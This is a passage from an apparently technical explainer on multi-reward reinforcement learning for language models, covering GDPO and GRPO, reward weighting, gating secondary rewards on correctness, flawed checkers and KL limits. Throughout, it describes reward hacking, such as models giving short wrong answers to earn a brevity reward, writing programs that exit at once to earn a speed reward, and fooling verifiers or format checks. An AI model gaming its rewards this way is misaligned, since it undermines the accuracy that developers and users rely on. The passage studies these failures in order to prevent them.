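With both methods, the model learned the easier goal first. When the researchers trained the smallest DeepSeek model, the length score rose to nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Liu and colleagues tried the obvious fix, giving length less weight, on the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

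Lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. The researchers conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one goal is much easier than another. They had more success giving the length reward only for correct answers, which the next section covers.

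Arithmetic explains much of this result without reference to difficulty. An answer over the limit loses w points of reward, so going over is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than w. At a weight of 1, that is impossible. At 0.5, the longer answer has to add more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 more than 25, though GDPO's rescaling changes the exact thresholds. Under GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model almost entirely stopped giving long answers on AIME and lost only about five points of accuracy, so few problems are likely to have met even the 50-point requirement. A developer who thinks of 0.5 as "half as important" may not realise how much accuracy the model can lose in exchange for shorter answers at that weight.

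### Independent tests

Other teams have compared GDPO with GRPO, mostly while proposing an alternative to both. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the tool-calling experiment. It used the same training data, rewards and starting models, but a newer version of the benchmark. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested tool calling, science questions and general requests. Hu and colleagues trained their coding models on a sum of seven rewards.

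| Test | Parameters | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Tool calling, He and colleagues | 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Summaries, out of 20, He and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 18.2 | 18.8 |
| Tool calling, Liang, Zhong and colleagues | 3 billion | 27.8% | 36.4% |
| Science questions, overall score, Liang, Zhong and colleagues | 3 billion | 68.7 | 68.0 |
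| Coding, Hu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Coding, Hu and colleagues | 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |

GDPO's one large win here depends on how strictly one marks the answers. Under the benchmark's own marking, the same models scored 51.3% and 52.1%. Liang, Zhong and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods on helpfulness and safety. Their version of GDPO may also not match the original. In their formula, the last step rescales the advantages within each group of answers instead of across the batch, which would erase the difference between winning on one reward and winning on two.

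They also found that correctness under GDPO dropped as they went from one reward to three, while GRPO trained on the sum of the rewards kept its correctness but learned the other goals less well. The drop under GDPO makes sense, since equal weights give each of three normalised rewards a third of the influence. A developer who adds rewards for format, length and tone to an accuracy reward dilutes the accuracy reward's influence each time, unless they also raise its weight.

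He and colleagues identify another weakness of normalising each reward separately. Once the policy has nearly mastered a goal, the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise, and normalisation inflates them. In their example, fluctuations of 0.05 become 1.41 after normalisation, while a real difference in the other reward becomes 1.73, and this is enough to swap the two best answers. Their remedy is to adjust the weights automatically, as the section on constraints discusses. Hu and colleagues keep the developer's weights and change only the number by which GRPO divides the total. Their method averaged 51.5% with the largest coding model, ahead of both GRPO and GDPO.

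The remaining reports provide less evidence. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a small model trained with separate normalisation maintained its best accuracy, while the accuracy of one trained on the plain combination gradually fell. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studies agents, separate normalisation prevented training from collapsing but scored below both matched baselines. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists four failed runs with variants of the idea and concludes that secondary rewards should depend on correctness, but some of those runs crashed or ran out of memory. Overall, the evidence supports GDPO as a modest improvement in some settings, but not the original paper's claim that the improvement is consistent.

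### Letting the data set the weights

Developers can also use a multi-head reward model, which scores an answer separately on attributes such as helpfulness, coherence or respect for privacy, then combines the scores into one reward with a weighted sum. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to choose the weights. Developers can make them equal, search for the values that do best on a benchmark (which risks tuning the model to the test), or train a small network to set them for each prompt.

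Li, Chen and colleagues propose using entropy, a measure of how evenly a rule spreads its ratings. If a rule gives rating z with probability p(z), its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

ENCORE weights safety rules by the entropy of their ratings, $H$, which is zero when every answer gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. In the ENCORE study, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules. The rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer that people had preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules. ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$, so a rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets about 1.6 times the weight of one with an entropy of 1.5. This reportedly beat equal and random weights on the safety part of RewardBench.

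ENCORE also offers a theorem as justification. If a rule doesn't rate the preferred answers above the rejected ones, fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula will leave that rule's weight close to zero. This is true, but it concerns uninformative rules, not high-entropy ones. A rule that spreads its ratings evenly from 1 to 5 and always rates the better answer higher has maximal entropy and is never wrong. Conversely, giving every answer a 5 produces zero entropy and doesn't distinguish between answers, yet ENCORE would give such a rule the largest weight. A judge that can't recognise factual errors might give every answer a 5 for accuracy. The correlation on these ten rules may be real without holding for other attributes.

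The theorem suggests that learned weights in general can undervalue factual accuracy. These methods weight a score by how well it predicts people's choices. Suppose a developer has a perfect measure of accuracy, but the raters couldn't tell which answers were true and chose by tone. The accuracy score wouldn't predict their choices, so fitting would give it a weight near zero. Because learned weights reproduce the raters' priorities, including their blind spots, a developer who knows that accuracy matters has to set its weight by hand.

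### Merging models instead of rewards

Another option is to train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies afterwards. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method that merges such policies when the model is in use. This lets a developer change the balance between rewards without training again.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues combine policies one token at a time. A single network acts as several policies, depending on which learned prefix precedes the question. Each reward has its own policy, and a further "negative" policy is trained towards answers that fail on any of the rewards. Before generating each token, the system multiplies each reward policy's scores for the candidate tokens by a chosen weight, adds them up, and subtracts a small multiple of the negative policy's scores.

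In the ideal case, mixing policies amounts to the same thing as mixing rewards. The best policy for reward $r_k$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}$. Raise each policy's probabilities to a power α_k, with the powers adding up to one, and multiply them together:

$$\prod_k \left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\beta}\right)^{\alpha_k} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_k \alpha_k r_k/\beta}$$

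The right side of the equation is the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards. So if a developer merges a style policy with an accuracy policy in the honey example, the merged policy still favours the showy, wrong answer under strong optimisation unless the accuracy policy has more than half of the weight. The equation is exact only for whole answers, and combining scores token by token approximates it. Merging separately trained networks by averaging their parameters has no such formula.

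Any advantage must therefore come from how training proceeds. Liang, Zhong and colleagues argue that rewards interfere less when each has its own policy, and their results give this some support. In tool calling, their method was level with GDPO on the strict measure of accuracy (36.2% against 36.4%) and 1.3 points ahead on the benchmark's own measure. On science questions with a small DeepSeek model, it led the best rival by almost 18 points overall, mostly because it followed the required format more often. On the harder set of questions, format compliance was 81%, against 26% under GDPO, and accuracy was 33%, against 28%. The weights can also be adjusted after training, and raising one reward's weight from 0.25 to 0.55 gave the best result on that reward each time. The method needs extra computation for every token, since each policy has to score it.

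### Qualities with no score

Adding a missing reward often helps. Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple compared captioning models that had the same starting point. For CapRL, an earlier model, the score for how well another system could answer questions from its captions rose from 70.0 to 82.6, but the captions tripled in length and did worse in head-to-head comparisons of quality. The Apple team rewarded correct claims, coverage of the image and good writing together. Their model improved on all three benchmarks they used, though it gained less than CapRL on question answering.

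None of these methods can do anything for a quality that has no score. The covariance rule from the section on unmeasured qualities shows what happens to it. For a quality u outside a weighted sum,

$$\text{Cov}\Big(u, \sum_k w_k r_k\Big) = \sum_k w_k\, \text{Cov}(u, r_k)$$

so u improves only while the rewards that happen to favour it outweigh those that work against it. A developer could reward the honey answer for kindness, clarity, thoroughness and a tidy layout, normalise each reward separately and tune every weight, and the claim about pasteurised honey would still cost the policy nothing. Choosing weights that make the total come out in favour of accuracy requires somebody to measure accuracy, at least on a sample of the policy's own answers.

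## Paying secondary rewards only for correct answers

A weighted sum of rewards gives credit for style whether or not the answer is right, so a wrong answer can outscore a correct one if its style score is high enough. Reward gating prevents this by giving a secondary reward, such as one for style or brevity, only when the answer meets a primary requirement, usually correctness. A program or judge must check whether the answer meets that requirement, and the method's worst failures come from mistakes in this check.

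### How a gate works

In a hard gate, the secondary reward counts only if the primary score reaches a threshold. Let r₁ be the primary score, r₂ the secondary one, w the weight on the secondary reward and t the threshold:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_1 + w\,r_2 & \text{if } r_1 \ge t \\ r_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues used a gate like this when they trained coding models with GDPO. A program earned partial credit for each test it passed, but it earned the length reward only if it passed all of them.

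A multiplicative gate has no threshold:

$$R = r_1\,(1 + w\,r_2)$$

When the primary score can only be 0 or 1, the multiplicative gate is the same as a hard gate, since a wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets 1 + w r₂. The two differ when the primary score allows partial credit, because the multiplicative gate gives partly correct answers part of the secondary reward. A more general option is a smooth gate, which gives r₁ + g(r₁) r₂, where g is any function that rises gradually from zero as r₁ increases.

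In the honey example with four answers, let r₁ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let r₂ be the style score, with w = 1. The plain, correct answer gets a reward of 1, the polished, correct one gets 2, and both wrong answers get 0. The table compares the share of correct answers under the best policy for this reward with the shares for two ungated rewards from earlier sections.

| Reward | 1/β = 0 | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 3 |
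|---|---|---|---|
| Style alone | 50% | 55% | 23% |
| Correctness plus style | 50% | 77% | 86% |
| Correctness × (1 + style) | 50% | 85% | 99.6% |

The policy also stays polished, because 96% of its answers at 1/β = 3 are the polished, correct one. The result no longer depends on how stylish a wrong answer can be, because every wrong answer gets zero reward.

### Why lowering the weight is less reliable

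In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) modelled what happens when the secondary reward is easier to earn than the primary one. The policy can pursue either the secondary reward, which it always gets, or the primary one, which it gets only some of the time. They prove that if the two rewards are weighted equally, the average GRPO update eventually leads the policy to pursue the secondary reward, even if it mostly pursued the primary one at first.

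Without a gate, as in the previous section, a long answer earns more on average than a short one only if it raises the chance of being right by more than w, the weight on brevity. Suppose a short guess at a maths problem is always wrong. If working at length solves the problem 10% of the time, w has to be below 0.1, but on an easier problem that the model solves 90% of the time, w only has to be below 0.9. A single weight for both problems therefore has to be below 0.1, which gives little incentive to be brief on the easier one. With a gate, the wrong guess earns nothing, so working at length earns more on both problems at any weight.

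This fits what the team found in experiments on mathematics and programming. Lowering the weight on the secondary reward delayed the loss of accuracy but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. In one example, the team asked models for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. A small Qwen model trained on correctness alone wrote 205 tokens and gave the right answer, 4. The same model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity wrote eight tokens and answered 1. Other models learned to write programs that exited immediately, because these earned a reward for speed.

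A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the brevity reward given only for correct answers solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% for the model trained on the sum of the rewards. The first model's answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. The brevity reward required answers of under 200 tokens, which is very short for mathematics, so the difference may be smaller with a looser limit.

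Their method also chooses which reward should control the gate. It trains briefly on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the policy least, on the theory that an easily exploited reward causes a large change. This picked correctness in every setting they tested, but it could easily go wrong. For example, a model that already writes warmly would barely change when trained on warmth, so the method might pick warmth to control the gate. A developer who knows that accuracy matters most can avoid this risk by choosing correctness directly.

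### Brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues tested a gate on the same seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on which lowering the weight on length had little effect. With the gate, an answer earned the point for staying within 4,000 tokens only if it was also correct. The first five rows below show accuracy on sets of maths problems.

| | Before training | GRPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, no gate | GDPO, gate |
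|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| AMC | 82.9% | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| Olympiad | 58.2% | 60.2% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| Minerva | 49.8% | 53.2% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| MATH | 93.6% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| AIME answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. GDPO with the gate was the only version that beat the untrained model on AIME, and it gave far fewer long answers than that model. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME but lowered it on three of the other four sets. GDPO's 4.6-point gain on AIME is less certain than it looks, because the test has only 30 problems and the gain amounts to between one and two of them.

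The increase in long answers is an expected effect of the gate. Without the gate, a short, wrong answer earned as much as a long, correct one. With it, a wrong answer earns 0 points, a long, correct one earns 1 and a short, correct one earns 2, so long reasoning earns more on average whenever it more than doubles the chance of being right. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 20% of the time with short reasoning and 50% of the time with long reasoning. Short reasoning then earns 0.4 points on average and long reasoning earns 0.5. On an easy problem, where the chances are 90% and 95%, short reasoning earns 1.8 and long reasoning earns 0.95. The MATH problems are much easier than the AIME problems, and under GDPO only 1.4% of answers to the MATH problems went over the limit.

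The gate also made the weight on length more useful. At a weight of 0.25, long reasoning has to raise the chance of a correct answer by only a quarter, instead of doubling it as at a weight of 1. When the researchers lowered the weight from 1 to 0.25 in steps, the share of long answers rose steadily under both methods. Without the gate, it had barely moved until the last step.

GRPO probably controls length less well because it loses information when it normalises the sum of the rewards. When only one answer in a group is correct, as happens on the hardest problems, GRPO gives that answer the same advantage whether or not it is short. GDPO gives it a larger advantage if it is short.

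### Rewarding the reasoning behind a right answer

Gates can also control rewards for good reasoning. In *Knowledge-to-Verification*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on agriculture, law and medicine, where most questions have no short answer that a program can check. They had a language model extract facts from text and link them, then hide one item and turn the rest into a fill-in-the-blank question. From a text about infant feeding, for instance, it might link honey to bacterial spores and the spores to infant botulism, then hide the name of the illness.

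The method, K2V, gives 6 points for filling in the blank correctly and up to 0.75 for the right format. A second language model checks the reasoning against a list of yes-or-no criteria written for that question. The share of criteria met, p, is worth up to one more point, but only if the answer is correct:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 6 \cdot [\text{correct}] + p \cdot [\text{correct}]$$

The bracket is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and with modified versions of it. The first three columns are for tests of agriculture, law and medicine, and GSM8K tests grade-school maths.

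| Reward | SeedBench | LawBench | MedQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61.6% | 38.0% | 75.9% | 72.9% |
| Answer, plus checklist for every response | 53.4% | 35.1% | 72.2% | 59.0% |
| Answer, plus checklist for correct responses only | 62.8% | 43.3% | 78.5% | 84.2% |

The last two rows differ only in the gate, so they give unusually direct evidence for gating. On these four tests, training with the ungated checklist did more harm than training without a checklist, while the gated checklist helped. On MATH-500, a harder maths test, however, the ungated checklist beat the answer reward alone, by 53.9% to 42.4%. Without the gate, the model wrote much longer responses, which met more of the criteria, and its reward for correct answers stayed low.

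The size of the harm is surprising, since a wrong answer could earn at most 1.75 points and a correct one always earned at least 6. The likely explanation is again normalisation, which turns small differences in the checklist score into full-sized updates when all eight sampled answers to a question are wrong. The model then learns to write wrong answers that look well reasoned. The gate removes the checklist score from those groups. Changing the 6 points to anything from 2 to 10 moved the gated model's scores on the three specialist tests by less than three points, which also fits this explanation.

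### When a correct answer still loses probability

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, used a similar gate for problems that involve images, such as geometry diagrams. Their reward compares the result of each step in the model's solution with a stored reference solution:

$$R = 0.10\,F + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,S\,(1 + 0.15\,K)$$

F is 1 if the format is right, C is 1 if the final answer is correct, S is the share of steps whose results match the reference, and K is 1 if the last step agrees with the final answer. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earns 0.10, even if most of its steps match. A correct solution that matches the reference at every step earns about 1.21. A correct solution that uses a different method may match no steps and earn only 0.35. The researchers acknowledge that valid alternative solutions can receive too little credit.

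GRPO can even make such an answer less probable. Suppose that four of eight sampled answers are wrong, three follow the reference, and one is correct by another route. The average reward is 0.55, so the answer worth 0.35 has a negative advantage. The gate guarantees that a correct answer outscores a wrong one with the same format, but training compares each answer with the group's average. With K2V's reward, where correctness is worth six times as much as the checklist, the equivalent answer would score 6.75 against an average of about 4.1, so training would favour it. Even with a gate, then, training can discourage correct answers that lack the secondary quality if the secondary reward is much larger than the primary one.

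Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points for Qwen models with two, four and eight billion parameters. Besides the gated reward, the training included supervised fine-tuning and exercises in spotting errors. Li, Sun and Zhao did not train a version without the gate, and they tested only one checkpoint of each model. Their results therefore show that a gated reward can be part of a successful procedure, but not that the gate contributed to the gains.

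### A smooth gate and the penalties it turns off

In the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a smooth gate and the failure that led to it. The book's failed runs with separate normalisation came up in the previous section. Verma trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The primary reward was F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer from 0 to 1. A bonus rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties discouraged excessive searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

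Verma first added all five reward terms. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of test answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. By then, about 88% of answers counted as supported by the retrieved text. Training collapsed around step 1,302, and doubling the maximum response length only delayed it.

The replacement multiplies the bonus and the penalties by a gate:

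$$R = F_1 + g(F_1)\,(\text{bonus} - \text{penalties}), \qquad g(F_1) = \frac{F_1}{1 + e^{-F_1}}$$

| F1 | Gate | Value of a half-point bonus | Cost of a half-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A good reason to prefer this to a hard gate is that a partly correct answer gets part of the bonus, so the model gets some reward for using evidence before it can answer perfectly. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that matters little because GRPO uses only the reward's value, not its gradient. The exponential adds little, since it multiplies F1 by between 0.5 and 0.73, so the gate behaves much like F1 itself.

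When an answer is completely wrong, the gate removes the penalties as well as the bonus, as the last column of the table shows. An agent that runs 20 nearly identical searches and then fails earns 0, the same as an agent that fails after one search. The wasted searches lower its reward only if its answer is at least partly right. Penalties can also be too strong. If they exceed the bonus by more than about 1.37 points, a perfect answer earns less than a completely wrong one.

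A developer could give the bonus only for correct answers but apply the penalties to every answer. That would discourage waste in failed attempts, but it would bring back some of the original problem, since a model can avoid every search penalty by guessing from memory. The penalties would therefore have to be small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. In a later comparison, a model trained without the gate got through training but did worse, though the book gives no accuracy figures. The measurements are also unreliable. Many of the early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, and two later evaluations of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved this discrepancy, which is larger than the fall in accuracy that motivated the gate. Verma's account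 is plausible and agrees with the K2V experiment, but it adds little independent evidence.

### Questions the model never gets right

If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, a gated reward is zero for all of them, so every advantage is zero too. With eight samples, this happens 66% of the time for a question the model gets right 5% of the time, and 92% of the time for one it gets right 1% of the time. Training on correctness alone also provides no signal about correctness in these cases, but a gate removes the signal about style, length and tool use as well.

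Much of that loss is deliberate, because the ungated K2V model learned to write long, wrong answers from the style signal in groups of wrong answers. The loss becomes a serious problem only when most questions are too hard. In that case, Verma recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning or easier questions, or giving partial credit for the answer.

Gating a secondary reward on correctness also makes guessing more attractive. In the section on factuality rewards, a model gains one point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer, so it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. If a right answer also earns a point for style, it is worth two points, and answering raises the model's expected score whenever it is more than 33% sure. An honest "I don't know" earns no style reward, however helpfully the model says it. A developer who adds a gated bonus has to raise the penalty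 for wrong answers, or reward declining to answer, to keep the model equally cautious.

### Scores without a natural threshold

A reward model's score is continuous, so someone has to choose the minimum score at which an answer receives the secondary reward. The two invented answers below are each scored from 0 to 1 on quality and brevity, with a weight of 1 on brevity.

| | Quality | Brevity | Gate at 0.5 | Gate at 0.7 | Quality × (1 + brevity) |
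|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Clipped answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.14 |

The clipped answer scores higher if the threshold is 0.5 and much lower if it is 0.7. At 0.95, neither answer would earn a brevity reward. A low threshold encourages the policy to cut an answer until its quality is barely acceptable, because the shortened answer still earns the full brevity reward.

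*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares hard and multiplicative gates in preference training. Hard gates at several thresholds did worse than multiplicative gates and made responses too short. Multiplicative gates shortened responses while keeping task reward about as high as with ordinary GRPO.

Multiplying learned scores can cause problems because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. If an answer has a quality score of −1, raising its style score from 1 to 2 lowers the product from −1 to −2, so training would discourage style in that answer. Developers have to convert such scores to a fixed positive range first, and the range they choose affects how strongly the quality score gates the style reward.

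### Answers with no single correct result

K2V avoids open-ended answers by turning facts into fill-in-the-blank questions. The trained models did well on specialist tests, but those tests consist largely of questions with definite answers. A reply to a worried parent contains many claims, so the developer has to decide what makes the whole reply correct.

The gate could open when factual precision reaches, say, 90%. The polished honey answer would then keep it closed, because only three of its four claims are true. But if the policy adds six true statements about sleep or coughs, nine of its ten claims are true, and it earns the full style reward while still making the false claim about pasteurised honey.

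Requiring every claim to be true closes this loophole but favours short answers, as the all-or-nothing factuality reward did. Early in training, nearly every long answer might also fail this test and receive no secondary reward. A developer could instead check only the few claims that matter most, such as whether the reply tells the parent not to give honey to a baby under one. Such a check has a clear yes-or-no result, but somebody who knows the subject has to write the requirement for each question.

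### A checker that accepts the wrong answer

The gate is only as reliable as the correctness check. If the checker in the four-answer example accepts the showy, wrong answer, that answer earns 1 × (1 + 2), or 3 points, while the polished, correct answer earns 2.

| Share of correct answers | 1/β = 0 | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 2 | 1/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects the showy answer | 50% | 85% | 97% | 99.6% |
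| Checker accepts the showy answer | 50% | 65% | 46% | 24% |

At 1/β = 3, the result is almost as bad as with a reward for style alone. The gate still gives no reward to the plain, wrong answer, but strong optimisation pushes the model towards the one wrong answer that passes the gate.

Occasional, random mistakes by the checker are much less dangerous than systematic ones. If the checker accepts the showy answer one time in ten, that answer earns 0.3 points on average, far less than the polished, correct one. It would have to pass more than two thirds of the time to earn more. When the mistake is systematic, the wrong answer passes every time, and running the same check again doesn't reveal the error. F1 makes this kind of mistake. If the reference answer is "honey is not safe before the first birthday", an answer that leaves out only the word "not" has an F1 of about 0.93 and opens Verma's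 gate almost fully. K2V's blanks have a similar weakness, since a false statement in the source text becomes the answer the reward treats as correct.

Developers often discover such gaps only after a model has exploited them. The reward in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplies the rest of the score by a format check, which requires a non-empty block of reasoning at the start of each response. The team also had to make the check reject placeholders such as "none", "null" and "no reasoning". The check covers only the format. For responses that pass it, the reward averages correctness with a set of secondary measures, such as length, so a wrong answer with full marks on the secondary measures earns as much as a correct one with none.

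A second, different check can sometimes catch what the first one misses. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the score from a program that verifies the answer by the score from a model that judges whether the solution resembles human work, so a solution must satisfy both to earn a reward. In a number puzzle solved with code, the policy could easily learn tricks that fooled the verifier but that the second model could easily spot. These tricks still earned a reward when the two scores were added, but multiplying the scores reduced the reward to zero. On a bug-fixing task, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

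This protection works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A false claim about pasteurised honey can read exactly like something a sympathetic nurse would write. A model that compares answers with human writing would accept it, and only a check with access to the medical facts could reject it.

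## Constraints and limits on optimisation

Instead of gating the style reward, developers can limit how strongly training optimises it, or require the policy's average accuracy to stay above a minimum. The first option is simpler because it needs no second reward. But without a measure of accuracy, training can't favour true answers over false ones, so the limit can only stop training before accuracy falls too far.

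### What a KL limit bounds

Besides using a KL penalty, developers can cap the model's KL divergence from the starting model. They often approximate a cap by raising the penalty weight β when the divergence exceeds a target and lowering it when the divergence falls below that target.

Capping a policy's divergence from the starting model limits how much training can change its answers. If the starting model gives an answer with probability p, a policy that always gives that answer has a divergence of log(1/p). The starting model gives the showy, wrong honey answer 5% of the time, so always giving it requires a divergence of about 3. If a developer caps the divergence at 0.24, the policy with the highest style reward is the one under 1/β = 1 in the earlier table, and it is right 55% of the time.

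A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives a bound that holds for any reward, however flawed. The share of correct answers can't change by more than

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 limits the change in accuracy to 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the bound is 100 points, which allows any change. The same bound applies to improvements, so a limit tight enough to guarantee accuracy also blocks most of the improvement developers train for.

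### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Unlike accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, a reward may have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then sometimes earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. This happens when the rewards of the starting model's answers are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

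A policy can exploit a heavy tail in the reward by very occasionally giving an answer whose reward is far too high. In these made-up cases, a heavy-tailed reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² and a light-tailed one with probability $e^{-x}$. The average reward rises by about 10 points in every row.

| Tail | Reward of the rare answer | Starting probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
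| Heavy | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |
| Light | 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 1 in 100 | 9.9 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with a smaller and smaller penalty by using rarer and more overrated answers, whereas with the light tail the penalty stays near 10 however extreme the answer is.

In the heavy-tailed case, the reward can rise sharply while the true quality is no higher than before training. Pinsker's inequality implies that accuracy barely changes when the divergence is close to zero, so the training fails to improve accuracy but does not damage it.

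Kwa and colleagues also proved that the true quality of the best policy can grow without limit as β shrinks. This happens when true quality has no upper limit and the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of that quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates the harm when it claims that strong optimisation of an imperfect reward "inevitably harms" quality at high KL budgets.

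Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is the weak point. In the four-answer example, no reward exceeds 2 points, so there is no heavy tail. Accuracy still falls to 23% because the most overrated answer is also false.

To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, the researchers examined the scores that two of them gave to tens of thousands of texts. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, one reward model's scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high scores. For a language model to produce the best one 1% of the time would take a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore offered little opportunity for this kind of failure, though the tests don't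 show that their errors are independent of quality.

### Stopping early and capping the reward

Early stopping limits the number of training steps instead of the divergence. A developer checks the policy's answers at intervals and keeps the version from just before they got worse. The developer has to check factual accuracy directly, because the style reward is still rising when accuracy starts to fall. Early stopping can't produce a better policy than the best one reached during training. If training followed the policies in the earlier table, the best one would give about 55% correct answers.

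Capping the reward can do better because it changes the end point of training. Capping the style reward at 1 point reproduces the earlier variant in which the showy, wrong answer scored only 1, and accuracy rises towards 86%.

A cap removes the incentive for extreme style but doesn't reward correctness, so it works here only because most of the answers that reach the cap are correct. If the showy, wrong answer had started with a probability of 30% and the polished, correct one with 5%, accuracy would approach only 14%.

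Capping each answer's reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because no single answer can then earn an enormous reward. Capping the policy's average reward is riskier. Once the average reaches the cap, the policy can improve its total only by reducing the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can stay at the cap with the smallest penalty by occasionally giving a vastly overrated answer and otherwise behaving like the starting model.

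### Keeping to familiar answers

A KL limit keeps the policy near the starting model, but the aim is to keep it where the reward model is reliable, which may be a different region. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) targets that region directly. Its reward model also learns to predict the next token in the answers it trained on. A token is unsupported if the reward model predicts that it is impossible at that point in an answer. The method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value in PPO's value estimates and leaves the values of supported tokens alone.

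The team tested the idea with an artificial judge, as Gao and colleagues did. They used an eight-billion-parameter model to supply the "gold" scores and trained three smaller reward models on its judgments. The reward models agreed with the gold judge 75.9% of the time on pairs of answers with only supported tokens, but only 58.1% of the time on pairs with unsupported tokens, which is not much better than guessing. Ordinary training produced more unsupported answers as it went on.

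With the new method, the gold score kept rising at all three sizes of reward model, while most of the other methods overoptimised. The policy could also safely move further from the starting model than it could under a KL penalty.

One of the rival methods was an ensemble, which scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) had found that an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. In the newer tests, ensembles often failed, probably because all their reward models scored the same unfamiliar answers too highly.

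Neither method would catch the false honey answer if the original raters had missed the error. The answer reads like ordinary advice, so every token could be supported, and several reward models trained on the same mistaken choices would all score it highly. Dai, Chen and colleagues say their method assumes a well-trained reward model.

### Requiring a minimum accuracy

To protect accuracy itself, the developer has to measure it. Let a(x, y) be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let τ be the required share of correct answers. The developer then wants to

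$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}[a] \ge \tau$$

The usual approach turns the constraint into a term with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[a] - \tau)$$

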